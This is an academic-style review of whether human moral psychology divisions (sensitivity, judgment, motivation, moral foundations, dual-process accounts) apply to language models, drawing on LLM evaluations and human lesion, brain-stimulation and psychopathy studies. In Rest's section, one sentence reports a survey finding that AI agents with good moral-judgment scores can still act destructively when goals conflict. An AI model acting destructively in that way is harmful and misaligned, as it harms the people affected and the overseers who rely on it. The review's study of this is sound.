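# Whether human moral psychology decompositions transfer to language models

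## Component models of morality and three ways they could transfer

Moral psychology is the study of how people recognise moral problems, judge them and act on them. Many researchers in the field use component models, which divide moral competence into parts that can succeed or fail separately. For example, someone may see that a manager is bullying a colleague and do nothing, while someone who argues well about fairness may not notice the bullying at all. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now give moral advice to millions of people, and researchers test them with questionnaires and categories that psychologists made for human beings. It is an open question whether those divisions correspond to anything real in a language model.

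During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, much of which concerns how people treat one another. During post-training, its developer shapes its answers with example replies, human ratings and automatic rewards. Neither phase teaches the model to notice moral issues before teaching it to judge them, as a curriculum might. If a model develops separate moral components, they are a by-product of training and need not match the human ones.

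Suppose a company asks a language model to summarise a sixty-page audit of a supplier. A sentence on page 41 mentions that the recruitment agency keeps the workers' passports. The summary covers delivery times, defects and costs, but not the passports. Asked afterwards whether an agency may hold a migrant worker's passport, the same model gives a careful answer about coercion and the freedom to leave. A component model of morality would explain this as a failure of moral sensitivity, the ability to notice which features of a situation matter morally, with moral judgment intact. A simpler explanation is that the language model has one ability to think about conduct, which works less well on long documents.

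The passport case is invented, but Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) produced something like it with short vignettes in *Discerning What Matters*. They had raters compare answers from six models with answers from lay people. On vignettes from earlier research, no model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of five moral skills, and four did better at identifying the morally relevant features. They then wrote twelve new vignettes, removing morally loaded wording and hiding the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Three of the six models did worse than lay people at identifying the relevant features in these. The raters' choices imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer would beat a lay answer about 53 times in 100 on the earlier vignettes and about 41 times in 100 on the new ones. No model differed significantly from the lay people at attaching reasons to the features or drawing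 a conclusion.

Newer models look better. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them 1,000 vignettes with and without distracting stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat history, then measured how close in meaning the moral features listed for the two versions were. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, against 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated vignettes. Kilov and colleagues call this stability necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity, since a model that produced the same boilerplate every time would pass. Researchers in both studies also asked the models for the morally relevant features, so neither study tested whether a model would notice them unprompted.

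There is less doubt that current models can reason about a dilemma once someone presents it to them. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had models write marking schemes for the analysis of 100 dilemmas. The schemes from three leading models captured 84 to 89% of the content of the schemes human experts had written.

### What the human models divide

The American psychologist James Rest developed the best-known component model in response to a problem with Lawrence Kohlberg's approach. Kohlberg had ranked people by the stage of their moral reasoning, but people who reasoned at advanced levels did not always behave better. Rest proposed four processes that together lead to moral behaviour. Sensitivity is recognising what is morally at stake in a situation, including who stands to lose and what one could do about it. Judgment is working out which course is right. Motivation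 is putting that course ahead of other things one wants, and character is carrying it through despite fear, fatigue or opposition. Good behaviour can fail at any of these processes, so testing one tells us little about the rest. In *The defining issues test and the four component model*, Bebeau criticised research on professional education on these grounds, because most of it measured judgment alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that act as autonomous agents, similarly concludes that models with good scores on tests of moral judgment can still act destructively when goals conflict.

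Bertram Malle, a psychologist, and Matthias Scheutz, a roboticist, began instead with what a robot would need before people could justifiably treat it as morally competent. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), they list five elements: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral cognition and affect, moral decision making and action, and moral communication. These are abilities, and they need not operate in sequence. The list comes from reflection on what competent people can do, and its length has varied. In *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014), Malle and Scheutz had counted four components, with norms and vocabulary as one. Later, in *Learning How to Behave*, they sorted the five into two constituents (norms and vocabulary) and three activities. In an interview for Brown Alumni Magazine's *Right from Wrong* (2014), Malle called it a "grave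 mistake" to think of human moral competence as one thing, and thought a single moral module in a robot would be just as bad.

Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph introduced in 2004, divides morality by subject matter. It holds that people have five evolved psychological systems, each responding to a different kind of social problem: care (suffering and the vulnerable), fairness (reciprocity and justice), loyalty (duties to the group), authority (hierarchy and order) and sanctity (purity and contamination). Some versions add liberty. Supporters cite an evolutionary argument and questionnaire data, but psychologists still dispute both the list and the evolutionary account. Many researchers who apply the categories to language models, including Kilov and colleagues, use them as a convenient way to cover the range of moral topics and take no position on whether the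 psychological theory is correct.

Dual-process accounts divide moral judgment by mode of thinking. In Joshua Greene's version, some moral judgments come from fast, automatic, largely emotional responses and others from slow, deliberate reasoning. Greene associates the fast mode with refusing to harm someone even for a good result, and the slow mode with weighing consequences. The evidence comes mostly from dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, combined with response times, brain imaging and the answers of patients with brain injuries.

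The four theories hardly compete, because they divide different things. Rest divides a process into stages, Malle and Scheutz list abilities, Moral Foundations Theory sorts moral content, and Greene separates ways of arriving at an answer. One division may therefore carry over to language models while another does not. For example, a model could represent cruelty and disloyalty separately but use a single process to get from noticing either one to reaching a verdict. It would then have a counterpart to Moral Foundations Theory but not to Rest's stages. Whether human moral components transfer depends on which components are meant.

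### Three claims inside "transfer"

We also can't answer the question without defining "transfer." Researchers use the word, or the idea, for at least three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that a human test measures the same thing in a model as it does in a person, which psychologists call construct validity. Pretraining can undermine this because the training text may have included the benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), so a good score can reflect memory. Even without this problem, matching human verdicts is a doubtful goal. Kilov and colleagues compare it to arithmetic, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would credit it with mathematical competence.

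A stronger claim concerns correlations. Give many tests to many people and some scores rise and fall together. A factor is an unobserved variable that statisticians infer from this pattern. In the simplest case

x_ij = λ_j F_i + e_ij

where x_ij is the score of test-taker i on test j, F_i is how much of the factor the test-taker has, λ_j is how strongly the test depends on it, and e_ij is whatever is peculiar to that score. With standardised scores, two tests should then correlate at the product of their λs, so values of 0.8 and 0.7 predict a correlation of 0.56. Now suppose that tests of noticing correlate at 0.7 with each other, that tests of judging do the same, and that the two groups correlate at only 0.2. No single F can produce that, and the analyst needs a second factor. The transfer claim is that scores from a population of language models show the same factors as scores from people.

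A factor describes differences between test-takers and may not correspond to anything inside any of them. A factor analysis of cars would probably find one big factor, because expensive cars tend to have better engines and better brakes, even though engines and brakes are separate parts. Language models could show the same pattern if developers with more money improved everything at once. Conversely, two factors could appear because developers differ in two post-training habits, even if no single model has a matching division inside it.

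The strongest claim is that a model has causally separate parts, so that one can fail while another keeps working. Testing this requires examining the model's internal computation. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. Attention heads, small units within the layers, bring information from earlier words to the current one. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations to detect a property such as whether a sentence concerns loyalty. Often the property corresponds to a direction, a vector in the space of activations. Researchers can add that direction to the activations to see whether the output changes, which is called steering. They can also remove or neutralise an internal part to see what the model needed it for, which is called ablation.

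A successful probe shows that information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. Steering and ablation can test whether it does. The result to look for is a double dissociation, in which one intervention impairs noticing but not judging, and another impairs judging but not noticing. Some papers already report roughly similar patterns for other divisions. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) describes one direction for the style of moral reasoning (by rules or by consequences) and another for the verdict, in three models. This fits a distinction Greene draws, but it does not show that the models have a fast and a slow mode. For moral content, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that the directions for six moral foundations are partly separate and do not merge into one moral detector.

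In practice, one of the three claims can hold while another fails. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found human-like responses to moral scenarios, test answers with little variance and only a weak version of the expected correlations, and moral foundations that a probe can read from the middle layers. Someone who judged transfer by any one of these findings would draw the wrong conclusion about the others.

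### The case for one capacity

The rival hypothesis is that models have a single moral capacity, and that the components are labels for the different tasks people use to test it. It predicts that tests of noticing and judging will measure the same thing, apart from noise and difficulty, and that any intervention that harms performance on one will harm performance on the other.

In its broadest form, the hypothesis also drops the distinction between moral and other judgments. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) ask whether a model judges a theft with the same mechanisms it uses to judge a rude remark or a risky shortcut. Moral psychologists disagree about this question in humans, with some treating morality as a domain of its own and others as one use of a general capacity for evaluating conduct. In 14 fairly small open models,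 Liga and colleagues found that the attention heads that affect moral verdicts have about as much effect on verdicts about prudence, manners, taste and evidence. This counts against a special moral module, but it leaves Rest's question open, since a model could notice and judge with different parts and use both for every kind of norm.

The single-capacity view can also explain the vignette results. Perhaps models find it harder to pick out the relevant facts in a cluttered story than to reason about them, in which case a gap between the two scores is not a dissociation. Another result is harder to explain on this view. In the second experiment of Kilov and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse than lay people at identifying moral features but better at recognising what further information it would need. However, a habit of asking for more information, picked up in post-training, could explain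 that too. The experiment could not settle the question because each answer built on the one before, and the design did not allow the team to test how the skills correlate.

### Components by assumption

Most research on models starts from the human divisions rather than testing them against this rival. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) draws on Rest's model and several other theories to lay out moral reasoning as a pipeline from assessing a scenario to facing the consequences. Kumar and Jurgens collected people's answers to dilemmas in six languages and scored three models on four tasks, such as predicting a person's choice and generating its consequences. The pipeline is a reasonable way to organise a dataset, but because its stages were chosen before any model answered, uneven scores across the tasks cannot show that models have stages.

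*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, July 2026) does the same on a much larger scale. This taxonomy divides the capabilities of language models into 14 domains and 91 subskills, taken largely from textbooks and research on human cognition. Moral reasoning has three subskills: judgment, motivation and implementation. The paper does not cite Rest, but these clearly resemble his last three components. Sensitivity has no label of its own, and detecting harm and intent falls under judgment. Rest used "motivation" to mean what a person puts first, whereas the taxonomy uses it to mean consistency between a model's stated principles and its outputs, including under pressure, which is easier to measure.

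Fang and colleagues say that their domains are hypotheses, not a description of how models work inside. They mainly use the scheme to map research, which concentrates on judgment. Of 15,934 papers on language models, 100 studied moral reasoning directly. All 100 covered judgment, 20 covered motivation and 11 covered implementation.

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) found much the same in a review of 69 papers, published between 2020 and mid-2025, that evaluate the moral competence of models. Forty-nine of these base their test cases on an explicit theory, most often Moral Foundations Theory, which nine papers use. Seven papers use established psychological instruments. All but one score the model's verdicts. Twenty-three look in some way at whether models weigh the morally relevant features, but by the review's count only one gives a model a raw stream of information from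 which it must extract the moral details itself. The other 68 present cases in which someone has already picked out those details. No paper checks whether the reasons a model gives are what produced its verdict. These studies can be used to rank models on judgment, but they provide very little evidence about whether judgment is separate from other components of morality. Until 2025, hardly anyone had run a test like the passport audit on page 41.

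## Human evidence that moral capacities are separable

Psychologists divide human moral competence into parts mainly because one capacity sometimes changes or fails while another stays intact, which they call a dissociation. They have looked for dissociations in people with brain injuries, clinical groups, children, and healthy volunteers whose brain activity they disrupted for a few minutes. Asking whether language models share the human divisions assumes that humans have them, but there is little evidence for some of these divisions.

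### What a dissociation can show

Suppose a woman fails task A after a stroke but still passes task B. This result, called a single dissociation, suggests that the two tasks depend on different abilities and that the stroke damaged only one of them. But both tasks might draw on one general ability, with A needing more of it. If A needs 80 units and B needs 40, a stroke that leaves her with 60 would produce the same result. This standard objection to single dissociations also applies to the vignette results for language models.

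A double dissociation requires a second patient with the opposite pattern, who passes A and fails B. A single general ability cannot explain both patients' results, because the second patient would have to have at least 80 units of that ability to pass A and fewer than 40 to fail B.

Even when two patients show opposite impairments, it can be wrong to infer that the mind has separate parts for the two abilities. If researchers test enough patients on noisy tasks, some pairs will show this pattern by chance. A single system can also break in more than one way. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), by the psychologist David Plaut, discusses damage to a small artificial neural network that linked written words to their meanings. Damage in one place hurt abstract words more and damage in another hurt concrete words more, although neither place specialised in either kind of word.

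Moral tasks also often have no agreed correct answer. An amnesic patient who can't recall a word list has made an error, whereas a patient who says they would smother a baby to save a group of people has given an unusual answer that some philosophers would defend. In studies of moral dilemmas, "impaired" usually means only "different from the comparison group", and people can differ because they lack a capacity or because they have different priorities.

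### Intent and outcome

One task avoids much of this by varying what someone meant to do separately from what happened. Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, used short stories. In one, a shop worker named Steve puts a box on a shelf above another worker, Nathan. Steve thinks either that the shelf will hold or that it will break. The shelf then either holds, or breaks and hurts Nathan. In their second experiment, 72 students read stories of all four types and gave the person in Steve's position between 0 and 6 punishment tokens. The first column of numbers below shows their average ratings, and the other two are calculations for an imaginary reader who has trouble using intent.

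| Story | Steve expects | Result | Students' rating | Outcome replaces intent | Outcome replaces intent a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral act | No harm | No harm | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Accidental harm | No harm | Harm | 1.55 | 4.47 | 2.28 |
| Attempted harm | Harm | No harm | 2.90 | 0.39 | 2.27 |
| Intentional harm | Harm | Harm | 4.47 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

The imaginary reader understands the stories but guesses Steve's intent from the result, so if Nathan is hurt, the reader assumes Steve meant to hurt him. This reader judges accidents as harshly as intentional harm and failed attempts as leniently as neutral acts. Ratings of intentional harm and neutral acts don't change, because the guess is correct in those cases. If the reader makes this mistake only a quarter of the time, accidents and failed attempts get almost equal ratings.

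The two unchanged ratings serve as controls. A participant who was drowsy or misunderstood the scale would rate all four stories closer to the middle. If participants ignored the outcome, ratings would fall towards 0.39 for accidental harm and 2.90 for intentional harm. Accidental harm is therefore the most useful of the four stories, since its rating rises when participants ignore intent and falls when they ignore the outcome.

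Two clinical groups rate accidents differently from most people, in opposite directions. Joseph Moran, Liane Young and colleagues (2011), in *Impaired Theory of Mind for Moral Judgment in High-Functioning Autism*, gave a task of this kind to a small group of autistic adults. These adults judged neutral acts, attempted harm and intentional harm much as other adults did, but they judged accidents more harshly and did not reliably distinguish them from failed attempts. They had passed a standard test of recognizing false beliefs, so they could work out what a person believed but gave it less weight in moral judgments.

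Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves callousness, shallow emotion and impulsive behaviour. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that offenders with psychopathy judged accidental harms more permissible than other offenders did, perhaps because the victim's suffering mattered less to them.

Together the two results come close to a double dissociation between using intent and responding to harm, but the studies tested different groups against different controls, and autism and psychopathy each involve much more than one altered capacity. The autism result also matches only half of the predicted pattern, since someone who had simply lost the use of intent would judge failed attempts more leniently as well.

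### Disturbing the use of intent in healthy people

Brain stimulation should give a cleaner test, because researchers can choose the region and compare similar people with and without stimulation. Most of this work has targeted the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the right ear that becomes more active when people think about what others believe. Young et al. (2010), in *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, disrupted this area with magnetic pulses. Participants then judged attempted harms as more permissible than after pulses to a nearby control region. This matches the table's prediction for someone who underuses intent.

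Live Science's *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation* reports that one experiment had only eight participants and the other only twelve. In the same article, Young described accidents as becoming more forbidden, which would complete the pattern, but Leloup and colleagues list no significant effect on accidents in their summary of the study. The shift was also modest, as Rebecca Saxe, whose laboratory took part, told MIT News in *Moral judgments can be altered ... by magnets* that the pulses biased people's judgments without reversing them.

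Later studies used weak electric currents, which can raise or lower brain activity depending on their direction, and got different results. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, divided 54 students into three groups of 18. When the current lowered activity on the right side and raised it on the left, condemnation of attempted harm fell from 8.92 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale. This looks like a replication, but condemnation of harmless acts also fell, from 2.61 to 2.11, which a failure to use intent would not explain. The three groups also differed by up to two points on attempted harm before stimulation.

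The experiments of Leloup and colleagues are even harder to reconcile with the other evidence. In the first, a weak current meant to lower activity in the region slightly increased blame for accidents, from 3.50 to 3.80 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.055). In the second, a stronger current of the same kind decreased punishment for accidents, from 1.52 to 1.18 (p = 0.005). Judgments of attempted harm did not change in either experiment. Leloup and colleagues suggest that the region helps people take account of mitigating circumstances. That may be right, but the two experiments differed in both question and current, and their effects went in opposite directions, so they only weakly support any account of what the region does.

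The right temporo-parietal junction (rTPJ) may not be specific to intent. *A causal role for right temporo-parietal junction in signaling moral conflict* (Obeso, Moisa and colleagues, 2018) linked it to conflicts between moral values and money when people decide whether to donate. *Rapid rTPJ-driven cortical interactions encode malicious intentions during implicit moral evaluation* (May 2026) described the neural basis of the asymmetry between intentional and accidental harm as still under debate.

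*TMS affects moral judgment* (Jeurissen, Sack and colleagues, 2014) compared the effects of stimulating two brain regions on two kinds of moral dilemma. Participants received magnetic pulses to either the temporoparietal junction or the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the front of the brain that researchers associate with deliberate control. According to the review *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, prefrontal pulses made people less willing to sacrifice one person for several in "personal" dilemmas, which involve direct physical harm. Temporoparietal pulses had the same effect in "impersonal" dilemmas, such as diverting a trolley with a switch. This pattern resembles a double dissociation within one experiment. But the review reports both effects for pulses delivered 2.5 seconds into the decision, one of four timings the team tested, so the result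 needs replication more than most.

The psychological distinction between intent and outcome is much better supported than the claim that any one part of the brain handles intent for moral purposes. Intent and outcome each had a large effect on the ratings that Leloup and colleagues collected before stimulation.

### Opposite effects of two brain injuries

The best-known lesion study concerns the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that people need for normal social emotions. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six patients with vmPFC damage on both sides of the brain, twelve patients with damage elsewhere and twelve healthy people. All responded to 50 scenarios: 18 without moral content, 11 impersonal dilemmas and 21 personal ones.

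The vmPFC patients answered like the comparison groups on the non-moral and impersonal scenarios. They also rejected the proposed act in all eight personal dilemmas that those groups found easy, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of raising it. But in the 13 "high-conflict" dilemmas, where a terrible act would save several people, the vmPFC patients' odds of approving the act (approvals divided by refusals) were 4.70 times those of the healthy group and 5.38 times those of the other patients. They were more likely to approve in all 13.

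Koenigs and colleagues argued that the patients knew the rules against harm and the rule in favour of saving lives, but lacked the emotional reaction that normally settles a conflict between them. Alternatively, the patients might have answered the high-conflict dilemmas oddly because those dilemmas were harder, since healthy people also took longer over them.

Evidence from a second type of brain injury seems to rule that out. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports on five men with damage to both hippocampi, which support memory and the ability to picture a scene. Given almost identical scenarios, the men approved the act in 33.8% of high-conflict dilemmas, compared with 65.0% for eleven matched controls. The two groups did not differ on the other types of dilemma. The patients had higher skin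 conductance, a measure of emotional arousal, than the controls. Most patients said they had followed a gut feeling against harming anyone, while controls more often described picturing the scene and weighing the future benefits.

The two injuries pushed answers to high-conflict dilemmas in opposite directions, which difficulty alone should not do. This is still not a strict double dissociation, because both injuries changed answers to the same dilemmas and neither spared a task that the other impaired.

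A worse problem is that each group of patients would look ordinary beside the other study's controls. The vmPFC patients approved 70.5% of the high-conflict acts, close to the 65.0% approved by the healthy controls in the hippocampal study. The odds ratio implies that the healthy controls in the vmPFC study approved roughly a third, almost exactly the rate of the hippocampal patients. Koenigs and colleagues recruited their healthy participants in Iowa and matched them to a mixed group of patients, while McCormick and colleagues tested only men, in Britain and some years later. Both effects may be real, since each group of patients did differ from its own controls. But showing that the two groups lie on opposite sides of normal would take one study with both kinds of patient and a shared comparison group.

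McCormick and colleagues also mention an earlier study that found no such bias in amnesic patients. The results could differ because those patients had less selective damage, or because they judged what was morally acceptable, whereas these five said what they would do.

The injuries also don't isolate two separate functions. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018) point out in a later review, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, that several nerve pathways join the two regions, and that an injury to one can disconnect it from the other and from the rest of the brain. Damage to either can make it harder to imagine scenes. They also describe vmPFC patients as neglecting intent, so the vmPFC matters to both the dilemmas and the two-by-two task. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025), a critique of Greene's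 dual-process account, objects that the six patients' damage included tissue that Greene credited with favouring the greater good, so on that reading they should have approved fewer sacrifices.

Evidence from the vmPFC patients also suggests that someone can know what is right but have little of the feeling that usually goes with it. This finding is less famous but may be more secure. All six patients had intelligence scores between 84 and 143, and earlier research had found that people with this injury keep their explicit knowledge of social and moral norms. Yet a clinician who relied on interviews and relatives' reports rated five of the six as severely lacking in empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

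### Knowing and caring in psychopathy

Psychopathy should be the clearest case of the gap between moral judgment and behavior. Young and colleagues describe the mixed findings as a puzzle, because people who behave very badly often perform normally on tests of moral judgment.

In 1995, James Blair tested whether psychopathic offenders could tell moral rules from conventional ones. Most people think that hitting a waiter would be wrong even if the restaurant allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas there would be fine with permission. Children make this kind of distinction from about age three. Blair's psychopathic offenders did not make it, and many researchers initially concluded that the offenders lacked moral knowledge because they lacked empathy.

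However, Levy (2013) points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that someone who didn't grasp morality should treat hitting a waiter as just another broken rule, wrong only if the authorities forbid it. Blair's offenders made the opposite error and called conventional offences wrong whatever the authorities said. Blair's explanation was that they wanted to look reformed.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove that incentive. They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy and told them in advance that half of the listed acts were wrong regardless of the rules, so calling everything wrong was no longer an option. Total psychopathy scores did not predict performance, but intelligence did, explaining 54% of the variance according to Levy.

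Levy objects that the new format changed the task by revealing how many acts belonged in each category and asking what most people would think. A clever prisoner could therefore succeed by knowing how others use moral words. Prisoners who scored high on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did do worse, which supports the objection. The objection seems to me only partly right as a point about competence, and it does not support Blair's conclusion, because the original task gave prisoners an incentive to answer falsely.

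*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared how 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands judged 21 sacrificial dilemmas. The groups' answers did not differ significantly, and all three approved impersonal harm more often than personal harm. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopathic people understand right and wrong but do not care.

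That title claims more than the data can support. A study with groups of 14 and 35 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. The psychopathic offenders did approve of the harm more often than the controls in 8 of the 11 dilemmas where it would benefit others, by 20 to 40 percentage points in four of them. The dilemmas also did not measure whether the men cared. Cima and colleagues inferred that they did not from their diagnoses and crimes, and from a stress test in which the psychopathic group showed no significant rise in the hormone cortisol.

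Larger samples suggest that moral judgment in psychopathy is slightly unusual. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis that found a small relationship between psychopathic traits and non-standard moral judgment. Studies may disagree partly because they word their questions differently. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students answered both whether a sacrifice was acceptable and whether they would make it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to make the sacrifice, but no more likely to call it acceptable. This fits a separation between judgment and motivation, although saying what one would do in an imaginary emergency is very different from doing it. The result also fits poorly with the Dutch study, which asked "would you" and found no difference.

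Psychopathy may affect some moral topics more than others. Levy cites studies in which people high in psychopathy scored lower on harm and fairness but normally or nearly normally on loyalty, authority and purity. This somewhat supports dividing morality by content, as Moral Foundations Theory does, regardless of the factor structure of the theory's questionnaire.

### Differences among ordinary people

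Brain injuries and clinical diagnoses are rare, so psychologists also study which moral traits go together in the general population. Guy Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues (2018) did this for utilitarian attitudes in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*. Four of the nine statements in their Oxford Utilitarianism Scale concern instrumental harm, or whether one may hurt an innocent person for a greater good. The other five concern impartial beneficence, or whether one should make large sacrifices for strangers.

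Utilitarian philosophy recommends both impartial beneficence (caring equally about everyone's welfare) and instrumental harm (harming some people when this does more good overall), but in ordinary people, scores on the two are only weakly related. People with more empathic concern tend to endorse impartial beneficence more and instrumental harm less. So a patient in the lesion studies who approves of pushing one man off a bridge to save five has given a "utilitarian" answer, but may have no unusual concern for the five.

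The CNI model, which Bertram Gawronski and colleagues published in 2017, separates the influences on a dilemma answer mathematically. It needs four versions of each dilemma. A moral norm either forbids the act or requires it, and the benefits of acting are either larger or smaller than the costs. The model assumes that a person follows the consequences with probability C. Otherwise the person follows the norm with probability N. Someone who does neither stays inactive with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. The chance of acting is then:

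- Norm forbids, benefits larger: C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)
- Norm forbids, costs larger: (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)
- Norm requires, benefits larger: C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)
- Norm requires, costs larger: (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

If a group has C = 0.3, N = 0.5 and I = 0.6, the model predicts that its members will act in 44%, 14%, 79% and 49% of cases, in the order above. A researcher can recover the parameters from these percentages. Subtracting 14% from 44% gives C, or 0.3. Subtracting 14% from 49% gives (1 − C)N, or 0.35, and dividing that by 0.7 gives N. With C and N known, the 14% gives I.

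The classic sacrificial dilemma gives only the first percentage. Suppose a second group acts in 55% of those cases instead of 44%. With the other two parameters unchanged, that increase could come from caring more about consequences (C = 0.44), caring less about norms (N = 0.1) or being less inclined to do nothing (I = 0.28). Neither lesion study used matched sets of all four versions, so their results can't show which of these the injury altered.

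An equation with three parameters does not establish that people have three separate capacities. The estimates depend on the assumed order of the steps and on participants agreeing with the researchers about which harms are larger. A manipulation that changes one parameter but not the others is better evidence. Gawronski and colleagues found that a distracting second task raised I and had little effect on C, whereas dual-process theory would predict that distraction interferes with weighing consequences.

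*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of work with the model, also describes an online study that applied it to psychopathy. Some participants judged what they personally found acceptable, and others judged what society would accept. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. If so, it is too simple to say that they know what society considers wrong but don't care.

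Direct tests of Rest's model are scarcer. Di You and Muriel Bebeau (2013), in *The Independence of James Rest's Components of Morality*, compared dental students' scores on measures of his components and found mostly weak relationships. That is what Rest would have predicted, but unreliable tests produce the same result. The correlation that researchers observe between two tests is roughly

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

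so if both tests have a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 shows up as 0.3. The tests also differ in format. Scoring a student's spoken response to a recorded case is very different from scoring a ranking of printed arguments, and differences of this kind lower correlations even when the underlying ability is the same.

### What develops first in children

Children acquire some moral capacities years before others. In a classic example from the 1930s, Jean Piaget found that young children often thought a child who broke fifteen cups by accident was naughtier than one who broke a single cup while sneaking some jam. Older children more often judged by intent.

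This could be a single dissociation that reflects task difficulty rather than separate capacities, since keeping track of someone's intentions is harder than counting cups. Children show this ability much earlier when the tasks are simpler. Ye and colleagues cite research in which even infants who cannot yet speak react against bad intentions that cause no harm.

In *The Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgment*, Fiery Cushman and colleagues (2013) asked children aged four to eight how naughty a character was and how much punishment the character deserved. Intent began to govern the children's answers about naughtiness before it governed their answers about punishment. Difficulty explains this result less well. The children had the same information about intent for both questions, so a general failure to understand it cannot fully explain the difference.

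Young children can also know a rule without expecting people to care about it. In *Children's Understanding of Moral Emotions*, Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian (1988) told children about a character who steals something desirable. Most four-year-olds knew that stealing was wrong but expected the thief to feel good because he now had what he wanted. Most eight-year-olds expected him to feel bad.

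Young children may know that stealing is wrong yet expect a thief to feel pleased, which psychologists call the happy victimizer pattern. Some take it as evidence that moral knowledge develops before moral motivation. That inference goes well beyond the evidence, because a child who predicts that a thief will be pleased may simply be making a sensible guess about thieves. Monika Keller and colleagues (2003) found that children expected happiness less often when they imagined themselves as the wrongdoer. The studies show that a young child can know a rule without linking it to guilt, but they provide less evidence about how the child would act when tempted to steal.

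### Which separations hold up

The evidence for separability is strongest for intent and outcome. Adults weigh both, children start using intent at different ages for different judgments, and at least two clinical groups make unusual judgments mainly about accidents. This evidence doesn't depend on the disputed stimulation results.

The separation between moral knowledge and moral feeling or conduct also has good support, mostly from vmPFC patients and people with psychopathy. It is less clear-cut than the slogan about knowing and not caring suggests, because tests of moral knowledge partly measure intelligence and the studies of psychopathy do not rule out small abnormalities in judgment. The two dimensions of the Oxford scale are well supported, but only as ways in which people differ from one another.

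Rest's full sequence is mostly theoretical. No single study discussed here separates all four of his components, and the lesion and stimulation studies barely test moral sensitivity. The patients in Koenigs and colleagues' study did not have to notice that smothering a baby was a moral matter, because the question made that plain. Motivation and character are also difficult to tell apart with hypothetical dilemmas, since participants don't have to give anything up or persist against opposition.

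There is even less direct evidence that the parts of Malle and Scheutz's list are separable. Showing this would require finding, for example, people who keep their moral norms but lose the vocabulary for them, and others who can still talk fluently about blame and obligation but no longer have a working system of norms. None of the studies above looked for such people.

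## Human moral questionnaires given to language models

The easiest way to look for human moral divisions in a language model is to give it a questionnaire that psychologists already use on people. Researchers often choose the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 scored items, six for each of five foundations. Half the items ask how relevant a consideration is to deciding what is right, such as whether someone acted unfairly. The other half ask for agreement with statements such as "It can never be right to kill a human being." A chatbot can answer all the items in seconds, and any set of answers produces a score, but researchers often don't test whether that score means the same thing for a model as it does for a person.

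### What a score assumes

Suppose a person and a language model both score 30 out of 36 on care. To conclude that they are equally concerned about suffering, a researcher needs a theory of how concern produces answers. The usual one is the factor model, now with an intercept:

x_j = α_j + λ_j F + e_j

As before, F is the respondent's level of the factor and e_j is noise. Psychologists call λ_j the item's loading. The new term, the intercept α_j, is the average answer to item j among respondents with F = 0. In a questionnaire with several factors, each item has a loading on every factor. A good item loads heavily on the factor it should measure and hardly at all on the others.

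Psychologists estimated these numbers on people. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue that we can't assume the numbers also hold for models. They compare making that assumption to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a reading although the robot has no pulse. The condition to check is measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same F have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever population they come from.

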